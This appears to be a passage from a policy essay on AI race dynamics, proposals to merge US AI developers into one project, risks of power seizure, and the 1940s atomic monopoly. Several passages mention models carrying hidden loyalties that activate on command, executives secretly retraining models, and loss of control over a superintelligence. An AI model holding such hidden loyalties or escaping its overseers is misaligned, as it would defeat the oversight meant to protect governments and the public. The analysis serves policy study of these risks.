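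The answer depends heavily on how dangerous AI is. If the risk at full speed is 25%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the risk is below about 12%, no reward for arriving early can explain why labs would devote half their computing to research. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the danger at 5 to 10%, although those estimates do not assume a takeoff at full speed. The optimal rule would also nearly halt capability research. A government that could impose only a one-year delay would get 28 of the 69 points.

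Better safety work does not remove the pressure to race. If every lab puts 25% of its computing into safety instead of 5%, the racing labs raise their research share to 75%, and the risk falls only to 54%. If the labs also follow a common rule, it falls to 4%. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord of September 2026 will not slow the race, since it provides for safety audits but lets each company choose its own speed.

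One company's restraint helps only a little. If one lab slows to the common pace, the other two reduce their research from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This reduction in risk is about a quarter of what the rule achieves when it binds all three labs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that rivals slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution.

Complete sharing works much better. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger that its research added. The labs would then slow to the same pace as under the rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign competitors can read what they publish.

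A single lab would also choose the slow pace, because it would have no rival to lose to and would bear all the danger itself. In this model, a monopoly and a common rule prevent accidents equally well. But a monopoly would spend almost six years with AI that nobody else had, which is the situation Forethought fears. A rule that slowed three labs equally would keep them level, so a government could still replace one with another. The government would first have to be strong enough to impose the rule on all three, though.

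### When rivals can watch each other

Companies can adjust their level of caution when a competitor slows down. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modeled two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. The risk of a disaster that ends all profits depends on the more advanced firm's technology, and it disappears once both firms have stopped.

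A monopolist would stop when the proportional gain in profit from going further no longer exceeded the added risk of disaster. With two firms, the more advanced one never stops before that point. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes further than a firm that always assumed its rival was about to stop would.

The two limits can be close together or far apart. In an example with two firms selling the same product, a monopolist stops at a technology level of 0.51, and competitors go no further than 0.59. In an example where the firms compete for shares of a prize, a monopolist stops at about 1.9, and competitors can both reach about 3.5. Rivalry is most harmful when a small advantage brings a large reward.

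The upper limit disappears if firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops first loses ground until its rival notices, and remains exposed to disaster during that time. If the delay is long enough, both firms may keep going until disaster strikes, even though each is responding sensibly to the other. Distrust can have the same effect. Fudenberg and Koh studied a case where both firms would prefer to stop at once if the other did, but each suspects the other will never stop. With little trust, they always race to disaster. With moderate trust, they might race or stop immediately, and with high trust, the chance that they race forever becomes very small.

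Faster detection usually helps, but at moderate levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so that neither stops first. Openness still looks much better here than in *Racing to the Precipice*, where information makes disaster more likely. The results differ because each of the two firms here can respond to the other's restraint with its own, while Armstrong's teams choose their precautions only once and take fewer when they learn that a rival is close.

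*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a second paper by the same economists, models firms that can pause and restart while safety knowledge improves steadily. Rivals race when the danger is low, hold back when it is high, and may do either at levels in between. This contradicts Tan's result that a greater catastrophe changes nothing, again because these rivals respond to each other. Two companies that agree the danger is high may therefore restrain themselves without a government forcing them to. If they think the danger is small, they will race even if they trust each other.

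Restraint is harder to sustain when companies can use new capabilities internally before anyone else sees them, because a longer delay lets a company that breaks its restraint build a larger lead before its rival can respond. Real delays can apparently be long, since nine months passed before the public learned of OpenAI's faster pretraining. Rules requiring companies to disclose their internal models would therefore help rivals slow down together and help the government supervise them.

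### Do people race when they fall behind?

All these results assume that companies calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) instead analysed the actual choices of 338 volunteers, who were recruited online and paired as rival companies.

In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. Safe development moved a player forward 1 step, and unsafe development 1.5. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately (2.4 instead of 1 if the opponent played safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the opponent played unsafe). From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player further ahead when the game ended won 100 points, and tied players shared them.

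The winner then risked losing everything. This risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. In a nine-round game, two players who always chose safe development would get 59 points each. Two who always chose unsafe development would expect about 61 points if the maximum risk was 10%, but only about 7 if it was 90%.

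Participants often chose unsafe development even in the 90% group. The preregistered comparison between the 60% and 90% groups showed no significant difference in how often participants made that choice. A separate test of their appetite for risk didn't predict their choices either.

Fernández Domingos and Han also looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. When a player was level with the opponent and had just played safe, the odds of playing unsafe next were almost twice as high if the opponent had just played unsafe. After both had played safe, each step a player was ahead reduced the odds by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks.

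The evidence for an effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker than the evidence for imitation. It is barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The estimate also depends on the players' previous choices, and is slightly in the opposite direction when a player had just chosen unsafe and the opponent safe. Since the researchers found these patterns after their planned tests had failed, someone needs to repeat the experiment with these hypotheses registered in advance.

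The experiment has further limits as evidence about companies. The players were individuals playing a short game, without boards, customers or regulators. Their unsafe choices endangered only their own winnings, while a real AI disaster would harm others. Most importantly, everyone had exactly one rival, so the experiment cannot show that competition made people less careful. That would require comparing them with people who played alone or against several opponents.

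In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) varied the number of players, using language models instead of people. In games with three to five players, the effect of adding competitors differed from model to model. Some models remembered the rules well but lost track of the score. These results are weak evidence of how executives behave, but they don't support the idea that each extra rival makes a race less safe.

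### When competition rewards safety

Safety can also win customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. Its example is travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. An agency that makes its chatbot safer has fewer costly accidents and can take business from the others. Competition generally leads such firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits.

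The supplier of the AI model has a weaker incentive to invest, and may invest too little, because its customers keep part of the benefit. The theoretical model also leaves out catastrophes and deals with ordinary errors, such as toxic output or unqualified advice, that more training data can reduce. The competitors in it are the travel agencies, not frontier developers.

Reputation could still discipline developers. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that releasing risky models could damage users' trust, which may give companies more reason to invest in safety than short-term competition suggests. It adds that nobody had directly studied safety investment in the AI market. However, customers can respond only to problems they notice, such as a chatbot that insults them, and not to a hidden loyalty that has no visible effect until somebody activates it. Competition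 is therefore most likely to improve the kinds of safety that customers can see, which matter least in a dispute with a government.

### From accidents to defiance

None of these models includes a government that a company could obey or defy. Linking racing to defiance requires the further assumption that a hurried company neglects the safeguards against its own leaders, or that it resists rules because its rivals would gain.

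Racing probably weakens the safeguards that stop a chief executive from secretly retraining a model. Like any other safety work, they take staff and time, and a company under pressure may cut both. But racing also produces AI that nobody, not even the chief executive, fully controls. An executive who planned to use AI to defy the government would need it to be reliable. Less testing makes a plot harder to detect but also more likely to go wrong, so its overall effect on deliberate defiance is uncertain, though its effect on accidents is much clearer.

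There is some evidence that racing makes companies resist rules. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one participant wrote that race dynamics directly increase lobbying for deregulation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that many AI companies fear falling behind more than paying for a rare disaster. If so, the threat of damages would do little to restrain them. But one expert's comment is weak evidence. Lobbying is also legal, and a company that persuades a legislature to drop a rule has not defied the government, even if the result is bad.

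The models also suggest that companies will object much more to a rule that binds only them than to one that binds all their competitors too. A rule that binds everyone puts no company at a disadvantage, and may save them all from a race they would rather not run. UChicago News quotes Bueno de Mesquita as saying that firms may support regulation for this reason. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said at Davos in January 2026 that they would favour slowing down if every competitor did. Such statements are weak evidence of what the companies would do, but they are consistent with the models.

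Racing and defiance are most closely connected through evasion. Gan's common rule leaves the reward for arriving first in place, so every company has a motive to cheat on the rule that would make the race safe. A lab that secretly goes faster than allowed raises its odds against a rival by about 8% for each month of advantage it gains. A company with no rivals has less reason to cheat on a speed limit, although it could hide a violation more easily.

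Close competitors also make punishment more effective. Suppose a government delays one of Gan's three evenly matched labs by six months for breaking the law. The lab's chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 24%, and the expected value of its business falls by about 15%. For a company with no rivals, the same delay lowers that value by only about 1.5%, because the prize will still be available when it resumes work. A company that fears falling behind therefore has good reason to obey a government that is able and willing to delay it.

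Racing is linked less directly to seizing power. In the models, companies race hard because winning is worth much more than coming second. Tan makes the strongest assumption, that the first to reach AGI would dominate everyone else militarily and economically. If a long lead gave a company no such power, companies would have less reason to race. The arguments about racing and seizing power therefore both assume that a long lead brings power, and some remedies address both problems. Requiring the leader to share its capabilities or profits would reduce both its power over others and its rivals' fear of losing.

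All this assumes that the competitors are under the same government. If a company's closest rival is abroad, halting the company for six months gives another country the advantage, so officials may prefer to overlook the offence. Gan's rule has the same weakness, because a domestic speed limit would not bind a foreign lab.

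## The proposal to merge Western AI development into one project

Merging the American developers into one project would end the race between them. Supporters also hope that pooling chips and researchers would keep the United States ahead of China. The merged project would have no Western rival, so the proposal comes closest to a direct choice between one developer and several.

### Who wants one project

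In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. MeriTalk reported that this was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations. Under the proposal, Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts, and the Pentagon would give the work a "DX" rating, its highest priority for supplies. The Washington Times (2024) described the goal as AI that surpasses anything China has created. But several companies could hold such contracts at once, so the programme would not require them to merge.

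*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024; posted publicly in July 2025) proposes a plan that does end in a merger. The US government, its allies and the leading companies would form a partnership modelled on the programme that built the F-35 fighter. The partners would order the next generation of chips, train one frontier model as a pilot, and spend more if the pilot went well. Chipmakers would then sell their best chips preferentially, and eventually exclusively, to the partnership for a set period. Developers outside it would run short of computing capacity and have to join.

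Officials have continued to compare AI development to the Manhattan Project. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, recalls that the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. But by late 2026 the US government had formed closer ties with the companies without merging them. In June, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026), the president said the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Such stakes would make the developers less independent of the government without changing how many there are.

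Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the White House Accord of September was voluntary and that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) found that Congress and the president were far from agreeing on what role the government should play. The Commission also had other priorities, and its vice chair, Mike Kuiken, said in August that a national data strategy was its most important recommendation, according to 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026).

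### One project compared with several

Hadshar and Davidson, who also co-wrote the 2025 report on coups, made the fullest comparison in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025). They use "centralising" to mean either merging the existing projects or shutting down all but the leader. "Western" mostly means American, because they expect no serious developer outside the United States and China.

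| What merging would affect | Likely direction | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Race among Western developers | Less racing | How far regulation could slow the race without a merger |
| Race with China | Unclear | Whether China would speed up as much as the United States |
| Concentration of power | More | How well the project is designed, and how concentrated power would become anyway |
| Information security | Unclear | Whether better defences would outweigh more serious attacks |

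Merging Western AI companies into one project would reduce racing between them, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still compete, and a government strong enough to merge the companies might have been able to regulate them instead. Merging would also end some useful competition, because rivals examine each other's systems for faults and publish safety research to look responsible.

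A merger would concentrate power because one project would hold the resources now divided among several developers. The project would also have less reason to share its best systems, since competition pushes companies to sell better products sooner and at lower prices. Audits would weaken, as they do when one company is far ahead, because there would be no comparable developer outside the project.

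Hadshar and Davidson insist most firmly that nobody should be confident either way. Their best guess is that merging the projects would do more harm than good, because it would greatly concentrate power and bring only small benefits. They think the government could regulate the domestic race and protect several companies from theft without a merger. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) below 10%. Someone who believes the 75% in Gan's racing scenario has far more reason to want the race ended, although Gan's common rule would end it without a merger.

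### The race with China

The merger's effect on the race with China depends first on the size of the American lead. A country that is far ahead can afford to slow down when the most dangerous systems arrive, so speeding up early might reduce racing later, as Forethought notes. Pooling all the chips could lengthen the lead. But a single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might merge its own developers or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. A president who had justified the merger as necessary to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause. Lawmakers of both parties backed keeping the lead at a hearing in June 2026 (Quaggin, 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*).

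China is also close enough for the race to matter. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models perform near the frontier, with support from state policy and capital. It attributed much of their apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. A developer can extract capabilities by training its model on another model's answers, which it can collect through a customer account without breaking in. Merging the American companies would not prevent this unless the new project also restricted its customers. The committee proposes to start by building an American alternative to the Chinese models, which would spread American AI more widely.

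Supporters of a race to build superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, usually argue that it would let its first owner defeat any other military. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that this is also a reason not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner that power, China would have good reason to sabotage or attack an American project before it finished. The Americans could also lose control of the system, and would then face something able to defeat a superpower. If they kept control, whoever ran the project would have a similar advantage over everyone else in the United States.

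By this reasoning, a rival is less likely to attack while it still believes it can win. A merger that gave the United States a long lead could therefore make the US government less hurried and China more desperate. Belfield thinks including allies would calm China somewhat, because a president could not easily persuade several governments and companies to join a surprise attack in secret.

Katzke and Futerman call the choice between racing and restraint a trust dilemma. Suppose each government values mutual restraint at 3, racing alone at 2, mutual racing at 1, and holding back while the other races at 0. If q is the chance that the other side holds back, restraint is worth 3q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so restraint is better when q is above one half. If racing alone were worth 4 instead of 2, racing would be better whatever the other side did, and the situation would be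 a prisoner's dilemma.

A publicly declared Manhattan Project would be strong evidence to China that the United States was racing, which would lower q, though verification could raise it. Katzke and Futerman expect verification to work because a superintelligence project would look different from civilian AI and be separate from the economy. That distinction was hard to maintain in 2026, when companies were selling their frontier models to ordinary customers. A merged project might be easier to watch than several companies, and Belfield suggests that an allied one could show adversaries when training runs begin and how much computing power each run uses.

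### When the developer joins the government

All frontier developers will probably work closely with the US government. But Forethought points out that there is only one president, and a single project could expect far more of the president's time than any one of several companies. The project would gain access to money, legal powers and perhaps military support, and the government would have less reason to restrain a developer it treated as its own.

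If Western AI development were merged into one project, the danger would be that its director and the president could act together against the rest of the government. A president who wanted to ignore the courts could ask the director for systems to monitor judges, organise loyal officials or replace disloyal ones. Competing companies might refuse such a request, and one of them might warn the public. In a merged project, resistance would have to come from its own staff, or from Congress, the courts, the state governments and voters, none of whom would have comparable AI. Regulators would be inspecting part of their own government, and the armed forces would answer to the president.

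Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies with the US president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. The company heads decide whether to release models that could eventually harm millions. A merger could give both decisions to the same person. Some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch, and members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's power to strike first. A merged project could have similar limits, but someone would have to impose them on the people the project had made powerful.

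The president and the project's director would have to trust each other to act together. The director might fear that the president would use the project and then take it over, and the president might fear that its systems secretly obeyed the director. This distrust gives some protection, which disappears if the president chooses a loyal director.

### The case for merging

Supporters' most practical argument for a merger is security. When several developers have nearly equal models, a thief can choose the one with the weakest defences. The research organisation RAND grades AI developers' security on five levels. According to Belfield, no company in September 2024 met the third level, which should probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Protection against a determined state requires the fourth or fifth.

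At those levels, staff might have to undergo intrusive vetting, work in windowless rooms and leave their phones outside. If only one company adopted such rules, it would lose researchers and fall behind. A government project could adopt them immediately, although it too would have trouble recruiting and would work more slowly.

Hadshar and Davidson answer that the government could impose the same standards on every company and help them comply. One project would also attract earlier and more determined attacks, and if it grew large enough, it would have as many people and buildings to protect as several smaller ones. But they admit they are not security experts. If the government can secure one site but not four, much of their case against merging fails.

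Supporters also want public authorities to make the decisions about powerful AI. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, objects to letting oligarchs control such a dangerous technology. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and a legislature can refuse to fund a public project. This is a strong argument against private control, but it supports public control of several developers as much as public control of one.

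Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven criteria, by his own judgement. An allied project comes first on five of them, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility. A purely national project comes first on security and last on resistance to misuse. So he expects an American project without allies to be easier to misuse than today's competing companies.

Allies could provide some outside checks on the project by demanding information, objecting to decisions or withdrawing, and several of them supply equipment or chips that it would need. But Washington would probably make the final decisions, and American security agencies would guard the data centres on American soil. Allies that left would not get their chips back, and those in East Asia rely on the United States for defence. Allies would have the most influence before the project had the equipment and chips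 it needed.

Merging Western AI development into one project might be unachievable even if it were a good idea. Belfield thinks outright nationalisation is very unlikely, because buying the companies would cost trillions of dollars and seizing them would provoke a long legal fight. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that, without a merger, rising costs will leave only one developer. For example, if AGI brings in $300 billion and costs each developer $120 billion to train, two developers that split the market equally would each take in $150 billion, enough to cover the training cost.

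### Checks that the project could undo

A merged project could have checks of its own. It might do only the early stages of training and the safety tests, then let many companies adapt and sell its models. Laws could forbid it from lobbying or investing in the media and require it to publish its risk analyses.

Forethought replies that these are all policy choices that a later government could reverse. A company with close competitors sells its best model because it would otherwise lose customers, while a monopoly would sell because a rule required it, and might be powerful enough to get the rule changed. Hadshar and Davidson say they have seen no convincing explanation of what would stop a project with enormous power from ignoring its checks.

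Competition isn't permanent either. Automated research could carry one company far ahead, and the remedies Hadshar and Davidson suggest are also policies. One would make the leader sell its competitors any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing used for its best model. A government could repeal this rule as easily as it could change a merged project's charter. But rival companies would have the money, the expertise and a strong motive to defend it, whereas after a merger the public would have to defend the rules without their help.

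Hardware could make some checks harder to undo. Belfield describes chips that would start a frontier training run only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic key. If allies and Congress held keys, a president could not start the run by changing a regulation. But the project would still have physical possession of the chips, and the keys would not control what it did with models it had already trained.

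### More possible plotters, stronger opposition

With more developers, more people are in a position to try to seize power, but each faces stronger opposition. Suppose a single developer has a 2% chance of trying over some period, and a 50% chance of success if it tries. The chance of a successful seizure is 0.02 × 0.5, or 1%. Now suppose there are four equal developers, each with the same 2% chance of trying, and that an attempt has only a 10% chance of success because the other three can help the government resist. The total risk is about 4 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.8%.

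These figures are invented, and a small change reverses the result.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds when there are four developers | Total chance of a successful seizure |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 0.8% |
| 12.5% | 1%, the same as with one developer |
| 20% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 3.9% |

Four developers are safer than one only if an attempt to act against the government becomes less than a quarter as likely to succeed. Rivals might easily reduce the chance that much if they are willing and able to expose a plot, but they might not if they stay neutral.

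The number of developers could also affect how likely anyone is to make an attempt. If worse odds deterred half the potential plotters, four developers would be safer than a single project as long as their attempts succeeded less than 25% of the time. But fierce competition could make attempts more likely by giving chief executives an excuse to skip internal controls. A merger might also make success more likely by bringing in the president. If that raised the chance of success to 80%, the single project's risk would be 1.6%, and four developers would be safer whenever an attempt at one of them had less than a 20% chance of success.

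Having four developers does not help much if one of them is far ahead. Suppose the leader keeps its 50% chance of success and each of the other three has 5%. The total chance of a successful coup is about 1.3%, which is higher than with the leader alone, because the weaker companies add possible plotters without adding much opposition. Failed coups can also kill people, and the chance that somebody attempts one rises from 2% with one developer to almost 8% with four.

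In the original example, merging adds only 0.2 percentage points to the risk of a seizure of power. If it also lowered the risk of an equally bad accident by one percentage point, it would be worth doing. To oppose merging, someone has to believe that it adds much more than 0.2 points to the risk of a seizure, or that it does very little for safety. Hadshar and Davidson lean towards both beliefs.

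### The unilateralist's curse

One person can carry out some actions even if everyone else opposes them. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) studied groups in which every member wants the common good and can act alone. Each member estimates an action's value with some error, so whether anyone acts depends on the most optimistic estimate. If each of N people independently has a chance p of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the chance that somebody takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

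In their example, the action's true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person acts wrongly about 16% of the time. With two people, the chance that at least one acts wrongly is 29%, and with four it is about 50%, although nobody has become more reckless or selfish.

Seizing a country is different, since others can resist. The curse assumes that every attempt succeeds however many rivals there are, so in the calculation above, four developers that each have a 2% chance of trying would produce a risk of almost 8%. The curse applies much better to releasing a dangerous open-weight model, which the other developers could not recall. It also applies to some kinds of defiance. An executive who sincerely believes the government is making a terrible mistake might publish a model or secret information to stop it, and with more developers, there are more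 executives who might reach that conclusion.

A single developer can block government work by declining the contract, while four developers can block it only if they all decline. If each independently has a 20% chance of declining, the government fails to find a supplier 20% of the time with one developer and 0.16% of the time with four.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people who could each act alone demand stronger evidence before doing so. In a version of their model where typical errors and typical values are both about 1, each member of a group of two should act only if they estimate the action's value at above 0.54. In a group of four, the threshold rises to 1. A forum reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, defends acting alone and observes that people tend to invoke the curse when they want to stop somebody else. One person can also expose a plot. A merger would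 remove rival developers who might find a hidden loyalty in a competitor's model. If there were three such rivals, each with an independent 30% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one would succeed is 66%.

Requiring everyone's consent creates the opposite problem, because one mistaken objector can block a good decision. If four parties held keys to a merged project's chips and made errors of the same size, they would block a training run with a true value of +1 about half the time. Officials who feared losing to China would soon want to take some of the keys away.

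## The American atomic monopoly, 1942 to 1949

The United States has already run one merged project to build a decisive technology. The Manhattan Project, its wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, tested one in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. For the four years in between, the US government alone had the most destructive weapon in the world, which makes this period the clearest historical test of how useful a large lead is.

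### A race against a rival that had stopped

American and British scientists began work on the bomb because they feared that Germany would get it. Refugees from Europe played central parts, and Makhijani writes that this fear was the overriding reason they joined. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, finds that the fear peaked in mid-1942. That June, Arthur Compton, who headed the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that the Germans might drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before American ones would be ready. He had no intelligence from Germany and assumed that German physicists knew as much as his own, which also helped his case for a faster American programme.

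Compton was right about what the Germans knew but wrong about what they would do with it. Around the time he wrote, Germany decided that a bomb would take more effort than it could spare and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. The German scientists were just as wrong about the Americans. Bernstein and Cassidy describe how the scientists, held prisoner in 1945, believed they were far ahead until they heard about Hiroshima.

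The Allies were slow to learn that Germany had dropped out of the race for the bomb. British intelligence worked it out by the end of 1943, about eighteen months late. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied that he could not accept the conclusion while any doubt remained. In February 1944 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, was still telling selected members of Congress that the country was probably in a race with the enemy. By June he was describing the race in the past tense. Samuel Goudsmit, who led a scientific mission into liberated Europe, concluded in November 1944 that there was no German bomb. Groves seems to have accepted this fully only in the spring of 1945, almost three years after Germany dropped out. Fudenberg and Koh's model shows how such delays can keep a race going after one side has stopped.

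Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, because Germany had given up on building its own. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls why others stayed. Many wanted to see whether their calculations were right, some expected the bomb to save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Most were content to let others decide how to use their work. Groves had told Rotblat over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When Rotblat resigned, the laboratory's intelligence chief forbade him to discuss his reasons with anyone.

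In race models, a developer eases off once its rival drops out. The Manhattan Project didn't ease off once Germany was out of the race, because by then it served other purposes and the United States was still at war with Japan. An official who hears that a company can't slow down because of China should therefore ask what Chinese developers are doing, and whether the company would slow down if they stopped.

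### A small and clumsy arsenal

The monopoly was much weaker than it sounds because the United States had few bombs. The Department of Energy counts 13 in 1947. *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, Gartner's table in a standard collection of American statistics, gives higher but still small numbers.

| Year | Bombs, Department of Energy | Total explosive power, megatons | Bombs, Gartner |
|---|---|---|---|
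| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

Military planners thought they would need about 400 atomic bombs to defeat the Soviet Union. According to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), President Harry Truman looked "grim and gray" when he learned in 1947 how few the United States had.

The armed forces would also have struggled to use the bombs they had, as Avey's chapter *The Soviet Union versus the United States* explains. Until mid-1948, only about 30 to 35 aircraft could carry an atomic bomb, and they needed foreign bases to reach Soviet targets. A crew of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one weapon. Together, the assembly teams could prepare two a day, so 50 bombs would have taken 25 days. When General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force in late 1948 and ordered a practice attack,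 no crew hit the target, and half the simulated bombs missed by more than three kilometres.

### The offer to give up the monopoly

In 1946 the United States offered to place its bombs under international control. The offer began with a report by a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and a group of consultants under David Lilienthal, whose leading expert was the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that their scheme relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

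Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the plan, made it tougher. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, identify three important changes:

- Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no member of the UN Security Council could veto it.
- The process would start with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States gave up anything important.
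- Private companies would keep a larger role in mining and refining.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the order of these steps a "hidden U.S. veto" because the Americans could have learned where the Soviet uranium was, then withdrawn from the plan and kept their bombs.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Every country would ban atomic weapons and destroy its stock within three months, and then they would settle how to check compliance. The Soviet Union would also keep its veto. Since only the United States had any bombs, each plan required the other side to give up its main advantage first. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes six months of debate in which neither government changed its position. A New York Herald Tribune story reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* reported that the UN's atomic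 commission approved Baruch's plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it.

Gentler terms would probably have failed too. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, points out that Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. In November 1946 he agreed to propose international inspection, but only within the Security Council system. Gromyko concluded forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and that he did not expect Truman to give up his.

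The monopoly gave the United States little extra bargaining power in these talks. Zaidi and Dafoe recount that James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, began as a hawk but moved towards cooperation after he found that the bomb did not help him bargain with the Soviets. The plan also shows why a leader's promise to share later is hard to believe. Rivals have to make their concessions while the leader is strongest, and nobody can punish the leader if it breaks the promise.

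### Berlin and the limits of Soviet caution

In June 1948 the Western powers introduced a new currency in their occupation zones in Germany, as a step towards a separate West German state. PBS's *Berlin Blockade* describes Soviet alarm at the prospect of a strong Germany. On 24 June Soviet forces cut the land routes to the western sectors of Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain and supplied the city by air, and Stalin ended the blockade in May 1949 without getting what he wanted.

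Avey finds a good deal of caution in Soviet behaviour throughout the monopoly, even when Moscow challenged the United States without an atomic bomb of its own. In August 1945, after Truman refused Stalin an occupation zone in Japan, the Soviet command forbade its forces to send any ship or plane towards Hokkaido. Soviet troops left Iran in May 1946, two months after the agreed date, and Moscow dropped its demands on Turkey when the Turks, backed by the West, refused them. In Berlin, Stalin applied pressure in an isolated place, made few preparations for a wider war and accepted defeat when the airlift succeeded.

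It is hard to judge how much of this caution came from the bomb. Avey has good evidence that Soviet leaders feared an atomic attack if war came, but little evidence that they considered this risk when they decided to blockade Berlin. The Soviet Union had also lost more than 20 million people in the war against Germany, which gave its leaders strong reasons to avoid another war even without the bomb.

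The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, which persuades an opponent not to do something, from compellence, which makes the opponent change what it is already doing. The American monopoly probably helped with deterrence. It did not compel Stalin to accept Baruch's plan, and the Western allies needed an airlift to get him to reopen the roads to Berlin.

### Why the lead bought so little compliance

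The shortage of bombs and suitable aircraft can't be the main reason the monopoly gave the United States so little leverage, even though spies had almost certainly given Soviet leaders the outline of American war plans. Nuclear powers still struggled to coerce other states after the shortage ended. By 1959 the American and Soviet arsenals together held more than 10,000 nuclear weapons, yet in 1964 the United States failed to make North Vietnam, which had none, stop supporting the Viet Cong. In 1982 nuclear-armed Britain could not persuade Argentina to leave the Falkland Islands without a fight.

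Soviet strength on the ground explains more about the 1940s. Avey reports that the Red Army had about 175 divisions in 1948 and could have expanded to 320 within a month of mobilising, while Western forces in Europe could muster about ten. American planners thought the Soviets could overrun continental Europe in about six months, and some thought two. If the United States had attacked Soviet cities with atomic bombs, it might therefore have lost its allies. Strength on the ground does not explain the failures against North Vietnam or Argentina, because neither could threaten anything so valuable.

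Reluctance to use the bomb is consistent with all these cases. Truman told his defence secretary in 1948 that he prayed he would never have to make that decision again, but would if necessary. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* (Perkovich, 2017) reviews a book by the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who give several reasons for such reluctance. A nuclear attack can destroy a city but is a poor way to seize territory or change a government. It would also outrage allies and neutral countries. And the target of a threat is usually defending something it already has, so it cares more about the outcome than the country making the demand does.

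Together these explanations suggest that threatening to use the bomb was too extreme for most of what Washington wanted. Stalin could refuse a plan for uranium mines because nobody was going to destroy Moscow over it. The threat was more credible against an invasion of Western Europe, because an atomic attack would have been a proportionate response.

### Proposals for preventive war

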